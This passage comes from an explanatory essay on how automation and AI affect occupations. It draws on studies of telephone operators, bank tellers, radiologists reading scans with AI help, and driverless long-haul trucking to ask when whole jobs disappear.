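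All three results are associations. Neighbouring steps may both go to AI because they involve the same files or the same kind of writing. The Claude records also can't show whether a person looked at the work between steps, so they don't establish that AI did any of these runs unsupervised.

### How suddenly the last task can go

In the chain model, a worker's hard task can seem safe while AI steadily improves, then be automated. Demirer and colleagues show this with a two-step example. The hard step takes a person 6 minutes, and the easy step takes 8 minutes by hand or 4 minutes to check if AI does it. AI quality is a number between 0 and 1. The AI's success rate is that number on the easy step and that number raised to the eleventh power on the hard step.

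| AI quality | AI success on the hard step | Person's time doing | Person's time checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Under 0.1% | 14 minutes | 0 | 14 minutes |
| 0.70 | 2% | 6 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| 0.90 | 31% | 6 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| 0.95 | 57% | 0 | 7.4 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0 | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

As the AI improves from 0.5 to 0.9, a person still spends 6 minutes on the hard step. At about 0.92 the firm switches to a chain, and the person no longer does that step. The switch hardly changes their total time, because the extra checking takes as long as the hard step did. After the switch, each further improvement in the AI cuts that time nearly 30 times as fast as it did just before. The worker loses the skilled part of the job first and most of the hours soon afterwards. How sharp the drop is depends on the assumption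 that AI gets good at the hard step late and fast.

A simple cost comparison can also produce a sudden switch. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds the cost of risk to both sides, counting errors, absence and quitting for the person, and unreliability, rule-breaking and damage to the firm's reputation for the AI. It spreads the AI's set-up cost over the number of times the firm uses it. Suppose that, with risk included, a person costs $11 a case and an AI costs $5 a case plus $600,000 to set up. At 90,000 cases the AI costs $11.67 each, so people do all of them. At 110,000 it costs $10.45 each, so the AI does all of them. In the basic model, the firm splits the work only if a rule requires some human share. The model is pure theory, and a real firm that was unsure of its AI's error rate would probably move the work across in stages.

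One reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in O-ring jobs become more and more valuable until "suddenly, you're not". The reader expected firms to wait until the tools for the other nineteen tasks existed elsewhere, then buy everything at once. Jobs whose tasks are separate would instead lose a few workers at a time, so people would have more warning.

The best evidence against sudden change comes from ratings of AI's work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. A model succeeded if a manager would accept the result without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates were only about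 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. AI was therefore improving on short and long tasks together, instead of going from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one kind of task at a time.

Mertens and colleagues calculate that, if the trend continued, AI would succeed at 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030 and would match an average worker almost every time by about 2035. Their calculation extrapolates from models that are now more than a year old. The study also gave the models all the information they needed in the prompt, which an employer may find hard to do.

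Work can disappear suddenly even when AI improves gradually. In the two-step example, the AI's quality rises smoothly, but human work on the hard step disappears all at once. Success rates also multiply across steps, which adds to the effect. If AI gets each of five steps right 70 percent of the time, it completes all five correctly 17 percent of the time. At 90 percent a step, it does so 59 percent of the time. A few years of steady progress on separate tasks could therefore turn a useless chain into one that a firm can rely on with a check at the end.

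How quickly a whole occupation is automated depends on whether firms reach their thresholds at the same time. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, Neil Thompson expects the effect on most occupations to be gradual and the fixed costs to favour large firms. Thompson co-wrote the studies by Li, Lashkari and Mertens and their colleagues, so the interview and the studies are not independent evidence for a gradual effect. Still, his reasoning is sound for firms that have to build their own systems. Each firm may automate the last task abruptly, but a large insurer will do so years before a small one, so the occupation will shrink slowly.

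If a supplier sold the same finished system to everyone, small firms could automate the last task at about the same time as large ones, without building anything themselves. Li and colleagues estimate that the share of visual work worth automating rises from 11 percent when each firm has its own system to 97 percent when one system serves a whole industry group.

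## Has any occupation been automated completely?

Automation has almost never eliminated an entire occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Machines took over many tasks in those sixty years, but nearly always left some of the work to people.

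Bessen counts a change as automation when machines take over tasks and each unit of output needs less labour. He separates this from falling demand, which ended the occupation of boardinghouse keeper, and from obsolescence, which ended that of telegraph operator. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, falling demand eliminated 32 of the 38 US occupations that have disappeared since 1950, obsolescence eliminated five, and automation eliminated one.

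Bessen was partly responding to Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 labelled 70 occupations by hand and judged 37 of them, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers, to be fully automatable with existing technology. By 2016 none of the 37 had disappeared. Three years is a short test, but the label described what computers could supposedly already do. Bessen concludes that either the label was wrong or firms faced large technical or economic obstacles to automating these occupations.

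### What the count leaves out

Bessen counts an occupation as surviving as long as somebody still works in it. If every occupation in the 1950 census had lost 95 percent of its workers, he would have found no complete automation. Telephone operators, who come close to this case, still count as survivors. They are one of the four occupations that Autor and Thompson found had shrunk drastically.

The count also leaves out work that moved to another occupation. Before desktop publishing, a graphic designer drew a page, sent it to a typesetter, marked corrections on the result and sent it back. With desktop publishing software, designers could make the corrections themselves, so publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters.

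Bessen finds the same pattern across US occupations from 1980 to 2013. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's employment grew about 1.7 percent a year faster than it would have without computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers more. The net gain was only about 0.45 percent a year, with well-paid occupations growing and low-paid ones shrinking. These are associations, but they suggest that workers can lose jobs because others in their industry use computers.

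### Elevator operators

Even elevator operators kept their jobs long after the machine could do the work. Fox News, citing NPR, dates the automated elevator to 1900 and reports that Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. The 1950 census still listed the occupation. The dates are rough, but they suggest that the last obstacle was passengers' reluctance to ride without an operator. A 1910 forecast based on what the machine could do would have predicted the end of these jobs about forty years too early.

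### What the dial telephone could do

The evidence on telephone operators is much better, because the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross have studied both the company that automated the work and the women who did it. That company, AT&T, was the largest employer in the US in 1920, and operators were about half of its workforce. Nearly all of them were women, and most were young, white and born in the US. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

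Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, describe how operators connected telephone calls. When a caller picked up the telephone, a light came on at a switchboard. An "A" operator answered, asked for the number and usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other line and completed the connection. At busy times an A operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets.

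Dial telephones let callers do part of the operator's work. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches until the two lines connected. The system handled local calls, but operators still had to connect long-distance calls, look up numbers, deal with emergencies and serve anyone who did not yet have a dial. In 1917 AT&T's engineers expected the equipment to reduce the number of operators in large cities by 70 to 80 percent.

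Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, use census records to show what happened to the occupation nationally.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T telephones with a dial | None | Almost none | 32% | 60% |
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Share who were white, US-born women aged 16 to 25 | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |
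| Operators at other employers' switchboards | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |

In 1940, when most AT&T telephones had a dial, the telephone industry still employed more operators than in 1920, because Americans were making many more calls. Offices, hotels and hospitals were also hiring operators for their own switchboards. Including them, the occupation had shrunk by only about 5 percent since 1930. But the number of young, white, US-born women working as operators in the telephone industry had fallen from about 108,000 to 42,000. The remaining tasks were harder, and telephone companies gave them to older, more experienced operators.

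### Why it took ninety years

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889. He reportedly suspected that the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. In 1940 a witness at a congressional hearing predicted complete mechanisation "in a few years", but AT&T did not convert its last exchange to dial, on Santa Catalina Island in California, until 1978.

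AT&T was slow to replace its operators partly because, for the first thirty years, the machines were no better. The company tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. AT&T also had to change much of the rest of its business. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and had to learn to dial. Exchanges needed new wiring, mechanics and another way to record calls for billing. Regulators had to approve new prices.

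In large cities, callers asked the operator for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits on the dial, so callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why such links delay automation. Suppose an activity such as billing, which depends on how calls are connected, costs $1 a call before any savings. Automating the connection saves 15 cents, automating the billing saves another 15, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves 20 cents because the two fit together.

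| What the company automates | Cost per call |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.80 |
| The connection only | $0.85 |
| The connection and the billing | $0.50 |

Automating only the connection makes the company worse off, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. The company has to change both together, and it can justify the investment only if it handles enough calls.

In Garicano's terms, the operator's job was a fairly weak bundle. Feigenbaum and Gross reject the explanation that AT&T waited to automate because operators also timed calls and wrote billing tickets, since the company reassigned those duties to other workers without much trouble. The task of connecting calls was hard to separate from the rest of the company's activities. A job can therefore last for decades even when its own tasks are easy to separate from each other.

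Over the next sixty years, how soon a place got automatic service depended mostly on its size. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 2 million for 2,000 subscribers and about a billion for 45,000. Manual service became slower and more expensive as a city grew, so AT&T gained most from automating large cities. By 1940 it had at least partly converted 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study, but only 7 percent of those outside the largest 500. Small exchanges stayed manual until the equipment improved or the town grew. Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it finally switched to automatic service.

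State-owned telephone services in Britain and Australia took about as long to automate as AT&T, which might have been slow to cut costs because it was a regulated monopoly. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia opened its first in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1991.

### What happened to the operators

Because cities switched to dial telephone service at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare them. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. If women's work changed in Lawrence in the 1920s in ways it did not in Lowell, the dial is a likely cause.

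They made this comparison for about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole town usually switched at once. They dated the switches using AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and found that 261 of the cities had switched by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison adjusts for city size. Women's employment had been following similar trends in cities that were about to switch and cities that weren't. After the switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

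Following the operators who already had jobs was harder, because most women changed their names when they married, which made them difficult to find in the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch to trace more than 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared most of them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

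Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in cities that had not. The gap is small beside the fall in jobs because most operators left within ten years anyway. AT&T recorded turnover of up to 40 percent a year. Those who would have stayed lost more:

- Operators aged 26 or over were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators, and about 7 points less likely to be working at all.
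- Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.
- Their occupations paid about 5 percent less, on average, than they would have without the switch.

The pay comparison uses the typical earnings of women in each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not collect data on income. It therefore misses any pay cuts within an occupation. A US Women's Bureau survey from the time suggests that some occurred. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had found work a year later, but many had spent time unemployed and earned less afterwards.

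Young women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. The dial had removed nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, US-born women, and perhaps a tenth or more of these women would have worked as operators at some point, yet the share in work did not measurably change. Among those who worked, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share employed as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and as typists and secretaries by 0.5. Their occupations paid about 1 percent less on average. The estimates cannot rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs, but a fall of that size is unlikely.

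Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for the women AT&T no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits the *new tasks* in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Employment recovered less in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. The recovery also happened while offices across the country were hiring young women, so it is weaker evidence that employment would recover from a technology that reduced hiring in many occupations at once.

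### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over the task that bank tellers were best known for, but the number of tellers grew for years afterwards. It rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to Autor's 2015 article. Bessen finds that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year after 2000, much faster than the labour force.

One explanation for why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers is that a branch with the machines needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run, which led banks to open more branches. Autor reported that the average branch had over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, but that there were more than 40 percent more urban branches. A third fewer tellers per branch and 40 percent more branches would leave about 93 tellers of every 100, so the new branches made up for most of the loss but probably not all of it. Changes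 in the law that made it easier for banks to expand also contributed to the growth in branches.

The growth did not last, and by 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 350,000 tellers, more than a third fewer than in 2010. Banks had begun closing branches after the 2008 financial crisis, and their customers increasingly paid bills, moved money and deposited cheques on their phones. Mergers and cost-cutting also contributed to the closures, so mobile banking does not explain the whole fall.

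| Period | What changed | Tellers at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Tellers handled most cash by hand | About 500,000 |
| 1980 to 2010 | Cash machines spread, and banks opened more branches | About 550,000 |
| 2010 to 2023 | Customers moved to phones, and banks closed branches | About 350,000 |

Demand for branches was elastic as long as customers needed to visit one. Cash machines had made each branch cheaper to run, but once people could bank on their phones, many had no reason to visit a branch.

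### When the service no longer needs the task

Cash machines left tellers with work such as selling loans and sorting out unusual problems at the counter. To need fewer tellers, banks only had to offer a service that enough customers preferred to visiting a branch, even if machines could not do this work as well as a teller. An occupation can therefore shrink or end while machines still can't do its bottleneck task, if a new way of providing the service makes that task unnecessary.

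In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the last task is the hardest to automate because the worker has extra time to spend on it, but that protection applies only if the firm keeps making the product in the same way. Suppose a transaction costs a bank $5 at a branch and 20 cents on a phone, and the teller gives better service than the phone. Improving the teller's service further won't bring back customers who care more about not travelling than about the teller's help.

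Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish automation, in which a machine does a worker's task, from technologies that support a new system in which nobody has to do the task. Cars replaced carriages rather than automating the work of carriage makers, and some of the lost work reappeared in car factories.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Bessen doesn't count airline check-in kiosks as automation, because passengers do the work that ticket agents used to do. But elevator passengers also began pressing their own buttons, and telephone callers began dialling their own calls. Telegraph operators are also hard to classify. Nothing replaced the telegram itself, but people with urgent messages could telephone instead. If the five obsolete occupations count as losses to machines, the total rises from one in 38 to six in 38.

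Workers have the same reason to worry in either case, but exposure scores cover only automation, because they rate the tasks in a job as it exists now. A score for bank tellers in 2005 could have been right about every task and still missed the effect of phones. Gans thinks researchers should also study changes in occupational categories as part of the effect of automation. If they keep the old categories fixed, they can miss work that firms have moved into a different job.

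### Patents and employment since 1850

Examples of individual occupations can't show how common each outcome is. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, looked for a general pattern in nearly two centuries of US patents. They had a language model with web search describe the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They used software to compare the meaning of these descriptions with that of patents from the same period, and counted a task as exposed if its description closely matched new patents.

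Researchers have measured how exposed an occupation's tasks were to automation on average and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks. Suppose two occupations each have ten equally long tasks. New machines do three of the first occupation's tasks completely, and 30 percent of every task in the second. Average exposure is 30 percent in both, but workers in the first occupation can move their time to the seven tasks the machines don't do.

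Schmidt and colleagues found that employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher average exposure. Among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew faster where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. This is consistent with the focus effect, though the study doesn't measure whether workers do the remaining tasks better. Schmidt and colleagues give telephone switching as an example of a technology that affected nearly all of an occupation's work, and expense-report software as one that affects a small part of an economist's work.

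Patents might follow changes in the labour market instead of causing them. To reduce this problem, the team used breakthroughs in one field to predict inventions in another. Advances in information storage, for example, led to better computers in the 1980s and 1990s. The results were similar in most periods, but not from 1880 to 1920, when the census was changing how it defined occupations.

The type of task also mattered. Employment consistently fell where technology could do manual tasks. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with employment growth before computers spread, but with losses after the 1960s. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no consistent effect. As with telephone operators, the losses came partly from young people choosing other careers, but employment also fell among people already in exposed occupations. The youngest of these workers gained most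 from having other tasks to move to.

The study compares occupations with each other, so it can't show whether technology reduced employment overall. It also doesn't observe when employers adopted an invention. Because it looks for patents that resemble a worker's tasks, it probably misses many cases in which a new product made the tasks unnecessary. For example, cars reduced the need for shoeing horses, but a patent for a car engine doesn't closely resemble a description of that task.

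Schmidt and colleagues also used their model to project the effects of AI. For more than a century, technology had shifted demand towards occupations with more education, higher pay and a larger share of women. They expect AI to partly reverse this shift because it mainly takes over cognitive tasks. The projection assumes that these tasks don't require much experience. If AI can also do work that people learn over many years on the job, the history of machines replacing manual labour is a weaker guide to who will lose work.

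## Why are radiologists still in demand, and does the same hold for truck drivers?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or perhaps ten, software would interpret X-rays and other medical scans better than radiologists do. Ten years later the US is short of radiologists, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

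Self-driving trucks also seemed close in the mid-2010s. They took about a decade to arrive, but driverless trucks now carry freight in Texas. Imas thinks truck drivers have more to fear than radiologists, because a long-haul driver's job consists mostly of one task, while a radiologist's combines many connected tasks.

### Hinton's prediction after ten years

Hinton said in 2025 that the remark had been only about image analysis. That narrower claim has held up fairly well, at least for chest X-rays. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI that other researchers had trained on about 250,000 X-rays by 2019. It was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists in the experiment.

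Hospitals can also buy a great many AI products for medical imaging, although published counts differ by a factor of more than two.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than 500 | Products in the American College of Radiology's directory |
| Over 870 | Radiology tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Imas gives the figure |
| 1,039 | Radiology tools on the FDA's list in early December 2025 |
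| 1,094 | Radiology devices that the FDA authorised up to the end of 2025 |
| About 1,230 | The same, plus 135 that it authorised in the first half of 2026 |
| 1,614 | AI devices for every medical specialty on the FDA's list in September 2026 |

Most of the differences come from dates and definitions. The third figure is from Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026), and the fourth is from a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA often adds devices to its list long after authorising them. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the list had 691 devices in October 2023, but the September 2026 version contains 807 authorised by the same date. Imas's figure probably comes from an earlier version. The College's directory is smaller partly because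 it covers only "pixel-based" AI, as one of the College's officers says in Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labour markets, estimates that the number of practising radiologists in the US grew by about 10 percent in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). In May 2026 the recruiting site RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open posts, a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their employment will grow 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

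Gans, who heard Hinton's remark in person, found the prediction compelling but didn't think the advice to stop training radiologists followed from it. A radiology residency takes five or six years, so if hospitals had taken that advice in 2016, almost no new radiologists would have started work since about 2022. One radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that fear of AI might still put medical students off the field and make the shortage worse.

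### What keeps a person in each case

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists also check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, discuss it with other doctors and sign the report. Some carry out procedures, such as taking a tissue sample while watching the needle on a scan. In *The algorithm will see you now* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that staff radiologists whom researchers followed at three hospitals in 2012 spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images.

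Herpfer concludes that radiologists spend more time on their other tasks when AI speeds up reading scans, and that the job will last until AI can do all of it. But the remaining tasks may not need as many people. If AI took over all the reading, which takes up 36 percent of radiologists' time, and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals could do the work with 64 of every 100 radiologists. If the number of scans also rose by a quarter, they would need 80.

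The share also varies widely within the occupation. Jeff Chang, who co-founded Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies per night shift at an emergency department. Over a ten-hour shift, that leaves three or four minutes per study and hardly any time for other work. A radiologist who reads scans from home all night has a job much closer to a truck driver's as Imas describes it.

#### Performance outside the test

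An AI that beats doctors on a collection of test images may do worse in a hospital. The hospital's scanners and patients may differ from those in the training data, and diseases will usually be much rarer than in the test images. Suppose software correctly classifies 90 percent of scans with a tumour and 90 percent of scans without one. If half the test scans show a tumour, nine in ten of its alarms are right. In a screening clinic where 20 of every 1,000 patients have a tumour, it finds 18 of them but also raises 98 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in six is right, and somebody has to review the false ones too.

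Regulators ask for little evidence that an AI device could work alone. About 97 percent of the AI devices on the FDA's list reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. IntuitionLabs describes a review of 691 devices in which only 1.6 percent cited data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1 percent reported patient outcomes. A large number of cleared devices is therefore weak evidence that any of them could work alone.

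#### Payment and liability

Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor does the final read. Suppose a hospital receives $40 for a read that costs it $25 of a radiologist's time, so it makes $15. If software does the read alone for $1, the hospital is paid nothing and loses $1, however accurate the software is. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the software missed a tumour.

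These rules require a doctor for every scan but, like the requirement for an auditor's signature, don't set a minimum time the doctor must spend on it. Chang's company sells software that writes the conclusions of a report and saves a radiologist close to an hour a shift. An AI that drafted the entire report might save much more.

#### More scans

So far, growth in demand has outpaced the time saved. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Radiology case loads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, or more than 3 percent a year, while the number of radiologists grew by about 1 percent a year. Chang says each radiologist has to read more studies every year and gets paid less for each one. Part of the rise in average pay may therefore be payment for extra work.

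Growing demand and a slow supply of new doctors would have raised radiologists' pay even without AI. High pay therefore shows that AI has not replaced radiologists, but not that it made their remaining tasks more valuable, as the focus effect would predict.

### What happens when radiologists see the AI's answer

Keeping a person in each case would make most sense if radiologists and AI did better together than either did alone. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists, whom they recruited through companies that provide remote reading. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients in four conditions:

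| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Without patient history** | X-ray only | X-ray and the AI's probability for each disease |
| **With patient history** | X-ray, the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results | All of these |

Every participant worked in all four conditions. In one version of the experiment, they never saw the same patient twice. In another, they assessed each patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the case. In a third, they answered first without AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues treated the combined judgement of five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience as the correct answer, because no definitive test exists for most of these diseases.

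The patient's history made radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Their estimates did move towards the AI's. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved their accuracy when they had been unsure themselves, and reduced it when they had been confident.

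Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came partly from the same X-ray. In an invented case that combines both mistakes, one patient in five has a disease, so the odds of disease are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with the disease, which makes the odds even, or 50 percent. The AI then detects a sign that is also four times as common in people with the disease. The radiologist treats this as independent evidence, which would quadruple the odds, but discounts it and only doubles them.

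| What the AI found | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate without AI | Radiologist's estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the radiologist had missed | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| The same shadow | 50% | 50% | 67% |

In the first row, the radiologist trusts the AI too little but still ends up closer to the truth than without it. In the second, the radiologist counts one shadow twice and would have done better without help. Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that if people's only mistake were underweighting the AI, its help would always improve their diagnoses. Treating overlapping evidence as separate can make the help harmful.

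They then calculated the best way to assign patients, given each arrangement's accuracy and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Showing the AI's prediction to a radiologist was rarely best. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own assessment, many more patients would be assigned to a radiologist with AI, so training might change the result.

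This finding conflicts with the way insurers pay for radiology. Medicare's rule allows a radiologist to read images alone or with AI, but doesn't allow AI to read them alone. If Agarwal and colleagues are right, the rule steers hospitals towards an arrangement that is seldom best. It also keeps radiologists in work. If AI alone handled 40 of every 100 chest X-rays, radiologists would have 40 percent fewer to read, even if AI were no better than they are at reading the other 60.

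The experiment used an old AI and one kind of scan, and newer systems may do better. The AI also never saw the patient's history, the one thing that helped the radiologists, because privacy law and logistics make such records hard to obtain for training. A hospital or software supplier could solve that problem, so the radiologists' advantage may be less durable than it looks.

### Has AI started reading scans alone?

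In at least one field, the FDA has allowed AI to make a diagnosis without a specialist. LumineticsCore, the first autonomous diagnostic AI, checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Radiology products mostly support radiologists. In 2026 the FDA cleared a product from Aidoc that uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. It triages scans, flagging urgent ones so that a radiologist sees them sooner.

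So no hospital has run the decisive test for radiologists, in which AI reads scans alone and insurers pay for it. Radiology is Garicano's main example of AI that is still below the autonomy threshold. In his model, AI that crosses the threshold displaces the people who know less than it does, at least when computing power is plentiful. If radiologists are judged only on reading X-ray images, that group would include 78 percent of those in the experiment.

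### A job built around one task

Imas predicts that jobs with few tasks are at more risk than exposure scores suggest, because automating the main task lets the firm stop paying the worker altogether. Suppose a driver's job has ten tasks, and a machine can do only the driving. If each task counts equally, the exposure score is 10 percent, but if driving takes 80 percent of the hours, the machine removes 80 percent of the work. The widely used rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* wouldn't count even that 10 percent, because it measures what a language model can speed up and doesn't cover self-driving vehicles.

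Long-haul drivers do more than drive, though, and somebody has to do the rest.

| Task | Who can do it when nobody is in the cab |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck and attaching the trailer | Staff at the departure terminal |
| Loading and unloading | Warehouse workers, who often do it already |
| Refuelling and checking tyres | Terminal staff |
| Driving between the motorway and the customer | Software on some routes, a local driver on others |
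| Stopping at weigh stations | The truck itself |
| Dealing with a breakdown and setting out warning triangles | A roadside crew |
| Handling delivery papers and talking to customers | An office, with software |

A truck driver's list of tasks is about as long as a radiologist's, but the tasks other than driving are easier to give to somebody else. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report has to check the scan, which can take nearly as long as reading it from scratch. A local driver who picks up a trailer outside Houston doesn't need to know what happened on the way from Dallas. In Garicano's terms, the driver's job is a weak bundle. Imas's argument therefore holds for long-haul driving, but mainly because the tasks are easy to hand off, and a short list of tasks is only a rough sign of that.

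Imas applies the argument to the roughly 3 million truck drivers in America. Most of them do jobs such as delivering to shops, carrying concrete or driving vans around a city, which involve more stops, more customers and harder streets than motorway driving. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020) that automated motorway driving would threaten 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs. The sociologist Steve Viscelli put the figure at about 294,000 in a 2018 report. Both estimates are around a tenth of Imas's total.

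Automation would also turn some long-haul work into local work. Suppose 100 drivers each make one 11-hour, 600-mile trip a day, and driverless trucks take over the motorway driving. At each end, a local driver spends an hour moving the trailer between the customer and the terminal, and each control-room worker watches ten trucks at a time.

| Work for 100 trips a day | Hours a day | People on ten-hour shifts |
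|---|---|---|
| Long-haul driving, before | 1,100 | About 100 |
| Local driving, after | 200 | 20 |
| Watching trucks remotely, after | 110 | 11 |

The firm needs 31 people instead of 100. Cheaper freight would add some work, raising the number to about 43 if drivers had accounted for 40 percent of the cost of a trip, the driving system were free, and the elasticity of demand were 1. The new jobs would let drivers sleep at home, but those jobs would be near the terminals, and Imas notes that many drivers are in their fifties and live in towns that depend on trucking.

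### Driverless freight in late 2026

Aurora, a self-driving company, began the first driverless commercial trucking on US public roads in 2025, between Dallas and Houston. Its second route runs 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. Trucking Dive reports that freight companies find this route hard to staff and that a driver struggles to finish it in a day. US rules allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour break, so finishing in one shift requires averaging 55 miles an hour. A truck with no driver can return the same night. On this route the company saves the driver's wage and gets nearly twice as many trips from each truck.

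| Date | Driverless miles Aurora had driven | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 100,000 | Five driverless trucks in service, El Paso route opening |
| January 2026 | Over 250,000 | Seven more routes on the way |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | Agreement to sell 500 trucks with Aurora's system to the carrier Hirschbach |
| Late August 2026 | – | Second-generation truck launched, with plans to build up to 1,000 in 2027 |

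The January figures come from Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and the later ones from Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). A full-time long-haul driver covers around 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's trucks did the work of four or five people between January and June. If 1,000 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year, they would do the work of 2,000 drivers, which is less than 1 percent of the long-haul jobs that Gittleman and Monaco counted. Aurora puts traffic on the routes it has opened or is opening at 3.6 billion vehicle miles a year, which is work for about 36,000 drivers.

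Until 2026, some "driverless" trucks still had a person in the cab. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that its new trucks will run without a "partner-requested observer", someone who was paid to ride along at a business partner's request even though the truck could drive itself. Aurora is also automating some of the smaller tasks in the driver's job. According to the letter, the system drives the seven miles between the motorway and Aurora's Houston site, and is practising at weigh stations. Control-centre staff watch the trucks and can advise them, for example on how to get past a closed lane, but they don't steer.

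Kodiak, a competitor, had not yet started driverless long-haul service by early September 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company had completed 93 percent of its safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe enough to run without a person, and planned to launch by the end of the year. This figure is hard to interpret because the last few percent may be the hardest. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed start-ups. Yet long-haul driving had always looked easy to automate, since it mostly consists of following a known route down a motorway. For about a decade, having one main task protected drivers well because nobody could automate that task.

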